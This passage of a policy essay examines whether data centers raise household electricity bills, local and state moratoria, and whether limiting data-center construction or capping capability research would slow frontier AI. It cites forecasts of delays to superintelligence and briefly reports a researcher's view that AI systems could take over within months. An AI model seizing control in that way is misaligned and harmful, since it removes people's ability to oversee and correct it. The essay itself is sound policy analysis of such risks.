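Suppose paying off the $3 billion, with interest and the utility's profit, costs $300 million a year. The utility's existing customers buy 40 terawatt-hours a year and already pay $1.6 billion a year in fixed costs, or $40 per megawatt-hour. A household that uses 1 megawatt-hour (1,000 kilowatt-hours) a month therefore pays $40 a month toward these costs. At full power, the data center would buy another 19.3 terawatt-hours a year.

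| Outcome | Fixed costs per megawatt-hour for other customers | Change in the household's monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| No data center | $40 | None |
| All customers share old and new costs equally | $32 | Falls by $8 |
| The data center pays for the whole upgrade and its share of the old costs | $27 | Falls by $13 |
| The utility builds the upgrade, then the project fails | $47.50 | Rises by $7.50 |

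When everyone shares the costs, the household helps pay for equipment it didn't need but still saves money, as long as the data center pays the same charge as everyone else. Other customers break even if the data center covers the $300 million a year it adds to costs, or about $15.60 for each megawatt-hour it buys. A utility eager to win such a large customer may charge it less than that. Martin and Peskoe argue in *How you subsidize Big Tech with your electricity bill* that utilities do give technology companies special rates and use their monopolies to shift the cost to the public.

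The stranded upgrade in the last row is the most serious risk, since many proposed data centers will never open. Ratepayer protection means rules that make data centers, not other customers, pay for the grid equipment and power they need. E3 counted at least 38 special tariffs that utilities created for large customers between 2018 and early 2026, 30 of them in 2025 or 2026. These tariffs commonly require long contracts, exit fees and minimum payments even if the customer uses no power. The White House promoted the same principle in a voluntary pledge in March 2026.

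The example also leaves out wholesale prices. If the data center raised them by more than $8 per megawatt-hour, the household would lose money even in the second row.

### What studies of actual prices find

Residential electricity rates roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 through 2024. In 2025 they rose by 6 percent, more than twice the inflation rate, according to Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates*. EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026) reports from federal data that the average household price had reached 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour by July 2026, up 4.9 percent in a year. Fuel, storms, wildfires and aging equipment affect these prices, and researchers disagree about how much of the increase data centers caused.

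The most favorable estimate comes from *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026), a paper led by the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute. The paper finds that a 10 percent increase in a state's data-center capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4 percent. This effect would have cut the average customer's rate by 6 percent between 2019 and 2024.

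Comparing states directly could mislead, because developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore use the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947 to predict where data centers were built. They argue that, after accounting for population and economic output, the highway plans affect electricity prices only through data centers. That assumption is hard to verify, because highways also attract factories and warehouses, which change the demand for power. The plans are also a fairly weak predictor of data-center capacity. The direction of the result holds under a test designed for weak predictors, but I am less confident in its size.

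In *Who Pays for Growth?*, Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026) followed individual utilities and reached the opposite result. They estimate that the arrival of data centers between 2010 and 2024 raised residential rates by 2.1 percent. At the July 2026 price, that adds a little under $4 to the monthly bill of a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. The increase was smaller where utilities made better use of their existing equipment, which is consistent with the fixed-cost argument.

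A third team, from Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, studied 385 data centers and the 42 utilities that serve them. It found that data centers added between 2020 and 2025 raised residential prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour, about 4 percent of the total increase over those years (Nordqvist 2026, *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*). Industrial customers paid $5.40 more per megawatt-hour. The team found a clear price increase only from data centers that rent space to other businesses, not from those that belong to the largest technology companies.

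The studies also conflict on which utilities' customers pay more. Meeks and colleagues find the largest increase, 5.6 percent, at investor-owned utilities and, according to EconoTimes, none at cooperatives. By contrast, a University of Southern California study links a doubling of a utility's data-center capacity to a 0.62 percent rise in household prices, mainly at cooperatives and municipal utilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026). The New Jersey State Policy Lab at Rutgers (2026) finds no statistically significant effect on household bills at the utility level, where regulators set rates.

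Through 2024, the average effect on households was probably small, and its direction is uncertain. Industry money supports several of the reassuring reports, including *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (2026), a review by Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy that Google's charitable arm helped fund. But Robin Millican, one of the review's researchers, cautioned that lower rates are "not automatic" and depend on supply and on how regulators divide the costs. Watten and colleagues also warn that supply shortages could reverse their result.

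In a Cornell study published in *Nature Energy* in November 2026, Cheng Feng and Fengqi You estimate that data centers paid only 38 percent of the $8.25 billion in grid costs that their growth caused in 2025, and that residents bore most of the rest, Bot Mutiny reports. One reason is that regulators often divide costs based on past consumption, and a data center that hasn't opened has none. The 38 percent figure doesn't by itself prove that bills went up. In the example above, the household still saves $8 a month when everyone shares the costs and the data center pays only about a third of the upgrade. The figure does show how much more households could save if data centers paid in full.

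Faster data-center growth could raise household electricity bills in Texas. Zhou, Xia and colleagues modeled the state's grid in 2030 with all 371 announced data centers running, a total of 38.9 gigawatts (*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, 2026). From May to October, households would pay 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour, or $16.40 a month for 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Wholesale prices account for 68 percent of the increase and transmission charges for the other 32 percent. The wholesale part alone is more than $11 per megawatt-hour, which exceeds the $8 saving in the example.

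Rules on who pays for new lines therefore can't fully protect households. New supply matters more than the division of costs in the Texas model, where exempting data centers from shared transmission costs raises the increase from 1.64 to 1.87 cents, while allowing new gas plants beside them lowers it to 0.92 cents. If new gas plants can go only at existing plant sites, building transmission as well as generation and storage cuts annual investment from $16.7 billion to $4.5 billion. This is good evidence for the movement's older case for transmission. The full 38.9 gigawatts will probably never open, but a quarter of it would cause more than half of the wholesale increase.

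### From local elections to statewide freezes

Voters reacted before most of these studies appeared. In November 2025, the Democrat John McAuliff unseated a Republican in a Virginia legislative district that includes part of Loudoun County, the world's largest data-center hub, after trying to link the incumbent to the industry. Georgia Democrats won two statewide seats on the state's utility commission, their first such wins in decades. The New Republic attributes those wins to anger over data centers and electricity prices. Georgia customers were also paying for the over-budget Vogtle reactors, so data centers were only one reason to be angry about bills.

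Local governments then moved quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* reviews a non-exhaustive list of 42 local measures on data centers, of which two date from 2024, six from 2025 and 33 from 2026. Fourteen of the measures are moratoria, including those in Denver, Minneapolis and Seattle. Officials usually say that their zoning code doesn't mention data centers and that they need time to write rules. Another 23 are zoning ordinances, which often treat data centers as industrial sites and require a public hearing for each one.

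On June 2, 2026, voters in Monterey Park, California, permanently banned data centers from the city. The measure won 86 percent of the vote and was the first such ban that American voters enacted themselves. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66 percent of voters chose to require a public vote before the city offers a data-center developer tax incentives.

Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium on data centers, but on July 14 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, used an executive order to impose the country's first. It stops permits for the largest data centers for one year.

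In August, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered regulators to freeze grid approvals for data centers until the state completed an audit. The freeze had a practical reason, since the queue for grid approval had grown to about 1,800 projects and 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand. Data centers accounted for about 90 percent of the requested power, roughly three times what they had requested the previous October. When the state asked 377 companies about their plans, only 28 replied. Depp objects that a freeze delays serious projects along with speculative ones, and would prefer to drive out speculators with deposits and deadlines. A short audit could help regulators set those deposits and deadlines.

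Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro's GRID standards offer data-center developers faster permits, tax incentives and coordinated state support. In return, developers must supply or pay for their own power, use a growing share of clean electricity, meet labor standards and commit to community benefits. The state House voted 134 to 68 in June to write the standards into law, but the Senate did not act. Shapiro later announced an executive order that ties some tax incentives to disclosures about energy costs, jobs and the environment.

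Like the Special Compute Zones, the GRID standards offer speed in return for commitments. The commitments Depp and the federation describe cover electricity, workers and neighbors, but not guarding model weights or letting the government test models.

### What the polls asked

The polls vary widely, partly because opinion changed and partly because the questions differ. Some ask about data centers in general, and others about one close to home. Climate Power's *Dallas Fed* asked about the source of the electricity.

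| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, October to November 2025, in The New Republic | Banning data-center construction | Opponents of a ban led by 2 points, then supporters led by 5 |
| Politico and Public First, in The New Republic, early 2026 | Data centers in general | 37% support, 28% oppose, 28% neither |
| Blue Rose for Climate Power, 2026 | Data centers that run on clean energy | 53% support, 28% oppose |
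| Same poll | Data centers that run on coal and gas | 31% support, 47% oppose |
| National poll in Watten and colleagues, 2026 | Data centers near the respondent | About 70% oppose |
| Quinnipiac, July 2026, in Depp | An AI data center in the respondent's community (Pennsylvania voters) | 74% oppose |

Heatmap's polls are the most useful for measuring change because they repeat a question about a nearby data center. Opposition rose from 42 percent to 71 percent in a year. In a June 2026 survey by the University of Illinois and Purdue University, rural residents were more concerned than people in cities and suburbs about electricity costs and the loss of farmland (Cross 2026, *Data centers have moved into rural America. So have the concerns*).

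None of these questions separates dislike of a large industrial building from fear of AI. In February 2026, the journalist Matthew Yglesias, a prominent supporter of the abundance agenda, argued in *I'm not convinced the "A.I. backlash" is real* that most opposition to data centers comes from worry about local effects, not about AI. The local measures mostly support his view. The three concerns that the Federation of American Scientists found repeatedly were noise, water and household electricity rates.

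In its interviews from later in 2026, however, several local officials and others said that complaints about specific problems had broadened over the previous six to twelve months into opposition to any data center at all. Some of those opponents may object to AI itself, or to the companies that build it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have linked those objections to data centers in a bill for a national moratorium. But a person can oppose every data center without having a view on the risks of frontier AI, and a quieter building with its own power supply would not reduce those risks.

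### Pricing, planning and the comparison with housing

Yglesias had taken the complaint about bills seriously from the start. In *Avoiding a data center electricity price apocalypse* (2025), he warned that rich technology companies could outbid everyone else for scarce power, so that most people would experience AI mainly as a higher cost of living. He also saw a chance for regulators to make these companies pay for new infrastructure that serves other customers too. He thought the outcome would depend on many separate policy choices, with no "simple bumper sticker answer."

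A year later, on the podcast Columbia Energy Exchange, Yglesias called rate caps and bans on data centers a possible "trap for progressives". He argued that customers' bills pay for the grid, and that the country will need a bigger grid for electric cars and heat pumps. He suggested a charge on large new users of electricity, perhaps a carbon price that only data centers would pay. More generally, he wanted to let AI companies spend their money faster "in exchange for them doing something".

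Fist and Datta had proposed the same exchange, but they wanted security in return, while Yglesias talked about infrastructure and cleaner power. A company will accept only so many conditions before it builds elsewhere, so each demand for cheaper bills or clean electricity could make it harder to demand model security as well. That would be a mild form of crowding out, but it isn't inevitable, since Biden's order included both kinds of demand.

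Local bans are a poor way to hold down bills. Kay and colleagues find that electricity trade between regions spreads higher wholesale prices to places with few data centers. Residents of New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Ohio already help pay for grid upgrades linked to data centers in Virginia, according to the Cornell study. A town that turns away a data center may therefore still pay more for electricity, and it gives up the tax revenue. A ban works much better against noise, because noise affects only people nearby.

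*No Free Ride*, from the center-left think tank Third Way, argues that states should decide how companies build data centers, not whether they do. Companies would have to cover their own costs and give residents a real say. The investor Garry Tan is more combative. In *Data Center NIMBYs Are Killing $1 Trillion in AI Infrastructure*, he compares opponents to homeowners who block housing and accuses them of using "the same playbook". The $1 trillion is the company value he claims is lost in a single year, a much more speculative figure than the cost of canceled buildings. His better evidence is Loudoun County, where he says data-center taxes brought in $111 million for schools and helped lower property taxes.

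The comparison with housing is partly right. In both cases the neighbors bear the nuisance while most of the benefits go to other people, and opponents of both use zoning hearings and lawsuits. But a city that blocks apartments makes its own housing more expensive, whereas it can still use AI if it blocks a data center. Data centers also employ few people once they open. A *Business Insider* analysis cited by the Revolving Door Project found that states give up $2 million in tax breaks for each full-time job. Unless the developer offers enough in taxes or other benefits, a town can therefore have sound reasons to refuse a data center, even if it would be wrong to refuse housing.

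### Whether vetoes restrain only the weak

Critics think the boom undermines the movement's central claim. The New Republic argues that the new data centers show "that we can build", or at least that huge corporations can. The Revolving Door Project quotes the writer JS Tan, who says America has lost the capacity "to build for the public". On this view, hearings and lawsuits stop a housing nonprofit or a transit agency, but a powerful company gets around them. In Memphis, xAI started running its turbines before going through the permitting process. More than a dozen local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements, and some City Council members knew nothing about the project.

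Powerful companies also lose, often to the same kinds of local bodies that turn down apartments. The New Republic itself says that communities are blocking or delaying "tens of billions of dollars' worth" of data centers, and Heatmap found that most canceled data centers were refused building permits. In Mooresville, North Carolina, commissioners refused to support a $30 billion project without knowing which company was behind it, according to the AI Now Institute. Chandler, Arizona, denied a data center a permit in 2025, and New Mexico's supreme court halted the permit proceeding for Oracle's Project Jupiter.

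Yet a developer refused in one county may build its data center in another, so a canceled project doesn't always mean less construction overall. American data centers more than doubled their electricity use in the five years to 2024, and that use has kept growing despite a wave of local restrictions. Transit agencies and transmission-line builders don't have the option of moving their projects to another state.

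Money also helps data-center developers win local support, and few builders of affordable housing could offer their neighbors as much. In Lancaster, Pennsylvania, the developers of two AI campuses agreed to put $20 million into a community foundation and a clean-energy fund. At the rate in IREN's contract with Microsoft, a 1-gigawatt data center would bring in that much revenue in about 18 hours.

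The critics are therefore right that veto points favor builders with money and a choice of sites, although such builders don't always win. Abundance writers can accept this and still want fewer veto points, since public projects would gain the most from removing them. The Revolving Door Project would rather keep public-interest lawsuits and strengthen pollution laws. It also wants a federal program to build public renewable power and transmission "at speed and scale". That program's lines would have to get past the same agencies, states and courts that delayed the Cardinal-Hickory Creek transmission line.

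## Whether limiting data centers would make frontier AI safer

Local officials who halt data centers mostly cite noise, water and electricity bills. The national moratorium that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in 2026 is also meant to slow AI down until Congress regulates it. If stopping construction makes frontier AI safer, abundance advocates who speed up construction are adding to the danger, even those who also support safety rules.

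### What the bill would stop

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on March 25, would ban building or upgrading AI data centers, including those already under construction. The ban covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid-cooled hardware or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack. Data centers already running could keep operating, and the bill doesn't limit the models that companies train in them.

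The ban would last until Congress passed laws that expressly ended it and met a long list of conditions. Federal officials would have to approve AI products before release, checking among other things that they do not threaten "the future of humanity". The laws would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers, share AI companies' wealth with the public, and ensure that later data centers don't raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or take subsidies. Affected communities would get the right to refuse a data center, and data-center jobs would have to be union jobs.

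In the bill's findings, Sanders makes the safety case by quoting the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out". He also cites the 2023 open letter that asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and a later call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. Both statements asked for limits on model development, while the bill limits data centers.

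The sponsors of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act have presented it differently. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's office called it a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24, and her statement in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) began with surveillance by immigration agents and AI-generated sexual images. In March, the Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, PBS, 2026).

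### From fewer buildings to slower progress

A ban on data-center construction reduces the risk from frontier AI only if it leaves AI companies with less computing power, the shortage slows development of the most capable models, and somebody uses the extra time to make those models safer.

The first link is fairly strong. AI companies spend an estimated $800 billion a year on data centers, so they are not short of money. In *AI is going to run out of power*, Horton (2026) cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that American AI data centers will grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 gigawatts by 2030. Mills (2026) reports in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* that Goldman Sachs expects the power grid to become AI's biggest bottleneck. In *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, Gillett (2026) argues that the country has enough electricity but can't get it to the right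 places. On either account, a company can't use its chips without a powered building to put them in.

Limiting data centers would affect the largest training runs first, because they need the largest sites. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, should draw 1.2 gigawatts at its peak, about a quarter of what Anthropic expected a single run to need in 2028. Developers can link several smaller sites for one run, which would reduce the effect of the limits.

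Computing power can keep growing for a while without more electricity. Training computation has been growing about fivefold a year, but Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that the power used for training only doubles each year, according to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026). The rest of the growth comes partly from better chips and longer training runs.

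Huxiu's *当美国无法建设数据中心，会对AI产生怎样的冲击* (2026), a rough Chinese analysis, extends this reasoning to a freeze on new data centers across the United States. It starts with about 60 gigawatts of American data centers of all kinds and assumes that builders finish the 57 to 90 gigawatts under construction but start nothing new. In this scenario, capacity levels off at 120 to 150 gigawatts around 2028, and frontier training continues as before until then. Afterwards, "effective compute", which counts better methods as if they were extra chips, grows about sixfold a year instead of 12- to 15-fold. The sixfold growth comes from a yearly doubling in chip performance per watt and a threefold gain from better methods.

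If models improve in step with effective compute, two years of progress at the old rate would take 2.8 to 3 years at the new one. Models that would have appeared at the end of 2030 would then arrive nine to twelve months late. That is a substantial delay for a measure that slows nothing before 2028, but the estimate depends on a simple extrapolation. The delay could be longer, because researchers need computing power to test better methods and might find them more slowly. It could be shorter if AI systems do more of the research.

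Sanders's bill is stricter than this scenario. It would stop work on sites already under construction, so the shortage would begin sooner. It also bans upgrades and counts server racks as part of a data center, so it might well prevent companies from replacing old chips with more efficient ones. In that case only the threefold gain from better methods would remain, and a year's progress would take more than two years.

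Companies could recover some of the loss by moving existing chips from customers to research. Inference will take two-thirds of AI computing power in 2026, according to a forecast in the Huxiu essay. A company that divided its chips this way could double its computing power for training by reassigning half of its inference chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a very different illustration, in which a developer already devotes 64 percent of its computing power to making models more capable and 19 percent to customers. That developer could add less than a third to its capability work even if it cut off every customer. In both cases, the company could make the shift only once and would lose income. Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition warned that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services", which would happen if companies gave research priority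 over customers.

Extra time helps only if people use it well. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on more capable models. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers it to 51 percent without delaying any AI model. A 25 percent chance falls to 14 percent. Of the rules Gan tested that also slow capability research, the best lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces useful results, which nobody knows. But they suggest that how companies use computing power can matter more than delay. A construction ban would not move any computing power into safety research, and it would probably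 make companies more reluctant to spare any.

Timing is a further weakness of limiting data centers. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported in November that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause. If Christiano is right, a freeze on future construction would come far too late, because the dangerous models will run in data centers that already exist. A freeze makes more sense for people who expect the danger in the 2030s.

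### Safety advocates disagree about the moratorium

Some people who take frontier risk seriously oppose the bill. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* criticizes the moratorium but treats Sanders's fear of AI as sincere, comparing it with his 1982 letter to President Reagan about nuclear weapons. When a reader objected that the bill opens with warnings about lost jobs and human extinction, the Asterisk writer replied that Sanders's public statement had led with electricity costs, the environment and jobs. That reply is only partly fair, given how his office announced the bill. Still, a campaign about electricity costs and water use could succeed without making any model safer.

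Another objection is that construction would move abroad. TBPN Digest's *Sanders and AOC introduce bill to halt all new data center construction* (2026) predicts that the investment would go to allies such as Canada and Australia. The bill addresses this by requiring the Commerce Department to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training and running models at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Jacobin's *Bernie and AOC Pump the Brakes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the targets as countries that do not sufficiently regulate AI, but the bill's requirement is stricter. A country would need laws comparable to the whole American list, including those on jobs and local consent, so probably no ally would qualify at first. Such a ban would make moving abroad much harder, but it would do serious diplomatic damage and would not affect chips that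 China designs and makes for itself.

The political objection is harder to answer by adding a clause to a bill. If voters come to associate AI safety with two of the best-known progressives in Congress, Republicans may reject other safety rules along with the moratorium. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* shows how easily this could happen. The conservative paper treats Sanders's earlier call for a moratorium as an attack on people who are getting rich and says it would undermine national security. The Texas freeze shows that Republicans will also limit data centers, but it was meant to clear a crowded queue, so it does little to make frontier risk a bipartisan concern.

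Supporters of a moratorium can reply that the threat of one gives AI companies a reason to accept a law. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, warned the White House about offering only limited regulation. If that fails, he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), "plan B is Bernie at the moment." The companies take such threats seriously. Anthropic listed moratoria among the risks in its October 2026 prospectus, and Huxiu cites reports that OpenAI executives met the day after the midterm elections to discuss whether to revise their expected data-center capacity for 2027. At least 21 large American projects had been canceled since July, almost as many as in all of 2025.

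The threat of a freeze would do more for safety if the bill set fewer conditions for ending it. An AI company that agreed to federal testing still couldn't build data centers until Congress also addressed job losses, profit sharing, climate change and union labor. A freeze that ended once Congress required testing and approval of frontier models would put more pressure on companies to accept those rules. But fewer of the unions and environmentalists who now support moratoria would probably support it.

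The government also has few other ways to slow AI development. No federal law yet lets it stop a dangerous model, though several pending bills would. A construction ban is crude, but inspectors can see a building site, whereas they need a company's cooperation to find out what its chips are doing. The bill proposing the ban has also drawn attention to warnings such as Hinton's. Because it is unlikely to become law soon, its effect on public attention and bargaining matters more for now than any delay it would cause.

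### Limiting research instead of buildings

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, has proposed several ways to slow frontier AI without limiting data center construction. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest starting with the simplest, a temporary order to stop improving frontier models. The government could then require companies to spend, for example, 70 percent of their computing power on customers and 25 percent on published safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Alternatively, it could let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. They prefer a limit on risk, for example less than a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe a month, as judged by independent assessors, but admit that this would take the longest to prepare and be the hardest to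 run well.

Larsen and Dean propose capping research on more capable models at 15 percent of a company's computing power. The company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. They roughly estimate that this cap, if it started in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress once AI does the research itself) by about a year. They don't think a year would be enough to make AI safe, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more lasting.

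A cap of this kind has clear advantages over a construction ban. It applies immediately to existing chips, and it gives customers more computing power and can do the same for safety researchers. But it is harder to enforce, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, and Larsen and Dean concede that they have no crisp definition of capability research.

It also preserves America's lead in computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and concludes that it has room to slow down. A long construction ban would erode that lead if China kept building. Someone who accepts Parrack's argument therefore has a safety reason to support the buildout, provided it comes with a limit on research.

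### What a six-week delay achieves

In November 2026, Anthropic provided a small example of a developer slowing its own work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He had called for a slower pace in September, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), but he still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

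In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The crucial assumption is that research and development continue during the delay. Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep running experiments and finding better methods, so the next pretraining run starts late but can use what they learn in the meantime.

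The project's analysis of a separate OpenAI proposal to limit pretraining suggests another reason. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that post-training, the later stages that teach a model skills and behavior, could turn existing pretrained models into an AI that matches the best human AI researchers. If so, delaying further pretraining would do little to delay the most dangerous capabilities.

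The forecast delay of a few days may still understate the effect of Anthropic's decisions. In a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Roger Dearnaley pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the forecast can both be right, because a pause can erase much of one company's lead while barely changing when the industry reaches a dangerous capability. The forecast also doesn't measure the value of better security. If six weeks of work stops a thief from copying the model, the pause was worthwhile even if the industry reaches that capability just as soon.

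Waiting periods have a larger effect in the same forecasts. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly better model for AI research, and Anthropic will try 14 days. Such a rule applies to each new model, so the delays accumulate. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the project's latest forecasting model and still found the gain disappointing, because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

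| Measure | Estimated delay | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) | Other research continues |
| 14-day wait before using new models for AI research | 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | Research continues on the previous model |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | Same |
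| 15 percent cap on capability research | About a year to an intelligence explosion (Larsen and Dean) | Starts in January 2027 |
| No new construction starts | 9 to 12 months by the end of 2030, calculated from Huxiu's growth rates | Builders finish current projects; progress follows effective compute |

The first four estimates come from one group's models, so they could all be wrong in the same direction, and they measure delays to different events. Even so, the differences are large enough to matter. Stopping one stage of training for a few weeks achieves little, while holding back research across the industry for years might achieve a good deal. A lasting construction ban would be one of the stronger measures, but it would take effect later than a cap and wouldn't require anyone to do more safety work.

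A pause at a single company could also be stronger than Anthropic's. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a leading developer stop all its frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller capability experiments too, and move its staff to alignment and products. The developer would resume training if its rivals didn't follow. The delay in Lifland's forecast is only six weeks because research continues, and this pause would stop that research without requiring the company to cancel any data centers.

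### How much risk does new power add?

The effect of the abundance movement's reforms on frontier AI safety depends on how much computing power they would add. Suppose faster permits brought 5 more gigawatts to the 50 that Epoch AI projects for American AI data centers in 2030, and companies used all of it for frontier research. At the 12- to 15-fold yearly growth given in the Huxiu essay, that 10 percent increase in computing power would equal about two weeks of progress. This would add little to frontier risk, and in practice the effect would be smaller because most of the power would serve customers. The transmission lines that the movement has sought longest take about a decade to finish, so they would have almost no effect on models trained before the mid-2030s.

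The buildout as a whole adds much more than any single permit. If power accounts for a factor of two in each year's growth, the thousands of decisions that keep data centers expanding bring dangerous capabilities closer by about a year over the rest of the decade. An advocate can reasonably say that one permit hardly matters, but that argument doesn't justify asking Congress to remove most of the obstacles to AI's power supply.

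A person can consistently favor building power plants and limiting AI models, but the limits have to account for data-center growth. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, capability research takes 64 percent of computing power, which would be 3.2 of the 5 gigawatts of American AI data centers in 2025. Capping that research at 15 percent of 50 gigawatts in 2030 would allow 7.5 gigawatts, more than twice as much, and better chips would multiply the difference. Lifland and colleagues would adjust the shares as models improve, which could prevent this increase.

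More data centers also increase the danger if a limit fails. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies under a cap could switch their chips back to capability research as soon as it ended, and progress would then jump. The more chips companies had serving customers, the bigger that jump could be. Abundance advocates who want both more data centers and a limit therefore have more reason than most to want one that a later president can't revoke in one sentence, as Trump did with Biden's order.

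## The permitting law of December 2026

Until late 2026, most federal help for data centers came from executive orders, which a later president can revoke. On December 3, Trump signed a more lasting measure, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, usually called BAAJA (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). The law changes how the federal government reviews pipelines, power lines, factories and many other projects. It also imposes stricter electricity rules on data centers than Congress has ever written for a single kind of customer.

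### From the SPEED Act to the signing

In December 2025, the House passed the SPEED Act 221 to 196. Its sponsors, the Arkansas Republican Bruce Westerman and the Maine Democrat Jared Golden, wanted to narrow NEPA reviews, give opponents only 150 days to sue and make it harder for judges to stop a project. They also wanted to protect approved projects from later presidents. A late change weakened that protection for offshore wind, and the American Clean Power Association, which represents wind, solar and battery companies, withdrew its support.

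Within days, the Trump administration halted five offshore wind farms that already had permits. Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse, the senior Democrats on the Senate's energy and environment committees, broke off talks on a Senate version. They had little reason to accept weaker environmental reviews in return for faster permits if the president could cancel any permit he disliked.

Other bills contained parts of the eventual deal. *The FREEDOM Act Permitting Reform to Protect Ratepayers*, from the free-market think tank FREOPP, describes one by the Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton and the Nevada Democrat Catherine Cortez Masto. The bill would have set enforceable deadlines for agencies and stopped the government from halting projects that had cleared their reviews.

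The House dealt with electricity bills separately, in the Ratepayer Protection Act. A committee approved it unanimously in July 2026, but the data-center industry objected to late changes, according to Davidson's *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026). The full House passed it on September 16, and Speaker Mike Johnson celebrated the vote in *House Republicans Pass the Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026). Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought it would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing and doubted that the Senate would pass it before the midterm elections, according to Howland's *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (2026).

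Two weeks later, Heinrich, Whitehouse and their Republican counterparts, Mike Lee and Shelley Moore Capito, addressed permits, power lines and data-center costs in one bill. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), is dated September 30. On November 7, the four released a revised text and described the changes as clarifying and technical edits in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Heinrich, Whitehouse, Capito, Lee Release Substitute Amendment*. Heinrich said the changes also responded to requests from Native American tribes.

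The Senate passed the bill 62 to 33 on November 19. Fifteen Democrats, including Minority Leader Chuck Schumer, voted for it, and two Republicans, Josh Hawley and Mike Rounds, voted against it, according to Edwards (2026) in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*. Some Democratic opponents objected to the bill's changes to environmental law and to state and tribal authority. Other Democrats answered that they could not get a better deal from a Republican president, according to DiGangi (2026) in *Permitting reform bill heads to House as Democratic divisions persist*.

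The House followed on December 1, voting 249 to 176. Most House Democrats voted no, but the bill needed the 46 who voted yes, because its other 203 votes were short of a majority. Democrats were about to take control of the chamber, and *Congress approves milestone legislation to boost data centers* (Blum, 2026) notes that any version of the bill was less likely to pass after that. Supporters in both parties therefore had a strong reason to finish before January. At the signing, Trump said, "A lot of people thought this couldn't happen," according to *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (Inquisitr, 2026).

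### What abundance groups contributed

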